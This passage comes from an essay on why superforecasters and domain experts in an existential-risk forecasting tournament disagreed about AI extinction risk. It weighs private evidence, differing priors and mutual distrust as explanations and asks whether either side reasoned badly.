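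Good records on other questions don't prove that forecasting skill carries over to catastrophic risks, though someone who weighs evidence well about elections may also weigh it well about pandemics. The superforecasters' records are especially weak evidence of skill with small probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments in which the superforecasters earned their reputation used questions that experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of such methods to fall towards zero for increasingly rare events, and say that we might wait centuries to learn who is calibrated on them. Even if skill does carry over, it would not tell us which group to follow, because the more accurate participants in this tournament took no consistent view of the long-term risks.

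Researchers can at least test how people handle small probabilities whose true values are known. Karger asked his interviewer for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she said one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. The example shows that a point of comparison can improve a forecast, but it doesn't show whether one would improve forecasts of extinction.

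### What could explain the gap

Private evidence on each side, as in the examples with switches and barometers, does not explain the tournament disagreement well. Participants exchanged reasons as well as numbers, and in the follow-up study each side understood the other's case after weeks of discussion. The groups agreed about natural extinction, where geological and astronomical records give everyone the same base rate. Some of what the experts knew about AI may still have been hard to convey, which would help explain why they did better on the four AI questions. But it can't account for much of a gap that was about 200-fold in the follow-up study and remained after 50 or 100 hours of discussion.

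Different priors explain the disagreement better than private evidence does. The worried participants and the sceptics started from different pictures of how the world changes, and nothing either side expected to see by 2030 would bring their views together. In the main tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Private evidence about AI would hardly raise someone's estimate of nuclear war, whereas a general belief that civilisation is fragile would raise all three estimates. How the institute recruited experts probably widened this difference, since 42% of them had been to an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have affected the superforecaster group, as three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong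 about the risks.

At least one group's estimate for 2100 must be a poor guide, and possibly both are, but no outcome shows which. The institute found that estimates of small probabilities can change greatly with how the question is presented. It asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. When it gave the same people a list of rare events with their known probabilities, the median dropped to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number on the list, so the second answer isn't obviously better than the first. By the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker for both. Experts and superforecasters agreed on 0.004% for natural extinction, which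 shows that the experts don't inflate every small probability.

There is also evidence of distrust. In the follow-up study, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that when someone whose reasoning people trust changes their mind, people take it as a sign of important news. Each side had the other's opinion in front of it for eight weeks, but that had no such effect. The sceptics' doubts about long theoretical arguments amount to distrust of a method. As with Alice and Bob's devices, this distrust is itself a difference in priors, but here no track record can correct it.

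The data therefore support different starting points, including different views about whom to believe, as an explanation for the disagreement much more strongly than they support private evidence. They can't show how much error each starting point contains.

### Is someone being unreasonable?

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence. They find it less puzzling if the participants were people of limited rationality who looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. The paper reports in support that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated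 how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

The overestimate is a mistake, which the organisers could check against the other participants' answers. The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence. Someone who expects growth to start slowly and then accelerate will also agree with everyone else about the next two years, and Karger himself says that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

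A reader who commented on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* put the charge more bluntly, arguing that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. In the reader's view, failing to bring clever people with good forecasting records anywhere near your position is therefore a very strong sign that your argument isn't good enough. The reader added that the two sides have different reasons for bias, since the worried are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by conceding that the risk is 2% or 3%. Another commenter had already explained the worried side's long arguments more charitably, saying that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it step by step, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened.

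The charge against the experts rests on the superforecasters' records, which don't cover catastrophes. The same charge could be made against the superforecasters, who failed to bring the experts anywhere near their view and did worse than the experts on the AI questions that have resolved. Neither group persuaded the other, which is evidence against the arguments of both.

The opposite answer is that the two groups could both be reasonable. If two people start from different priors, the theorem that discussion should bring them to agreement doesn't apply. The view that peers should split the difference doesn't clearly apply either, because nobody has measured anyone's skill at forecasting extinction. The experts' final forecast on AI, 3%, was close to the 3.25% midpoint of the two groups' opening medians, but the superforecasters moved away from that midpoint. Many participants in the follow-up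 study also stressed that they weren't confident about distant events, which fits better with honest uncertainty than with dogmatism.

The second answer is the more plausible one about the disagreement itself. But a participant who relies on it can no longer say that their number is simply what the evidence implies, because other people studied the same evidence for weeks, understood the same arguments, and arrived at a number many times larger or smaller.

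The disagreement affects anyone who has to act on the forecasts. Clancy's conclusions about the value of faster science depend heavily on which group's numbers he uses. Karger advises running the calculation with both groups' numbers and treating the decision as uncertain if 0.3% and 3% lead to different decisions. Sometimes both lead to the same decision. Several of the sceptics found even their own low forecasts worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.
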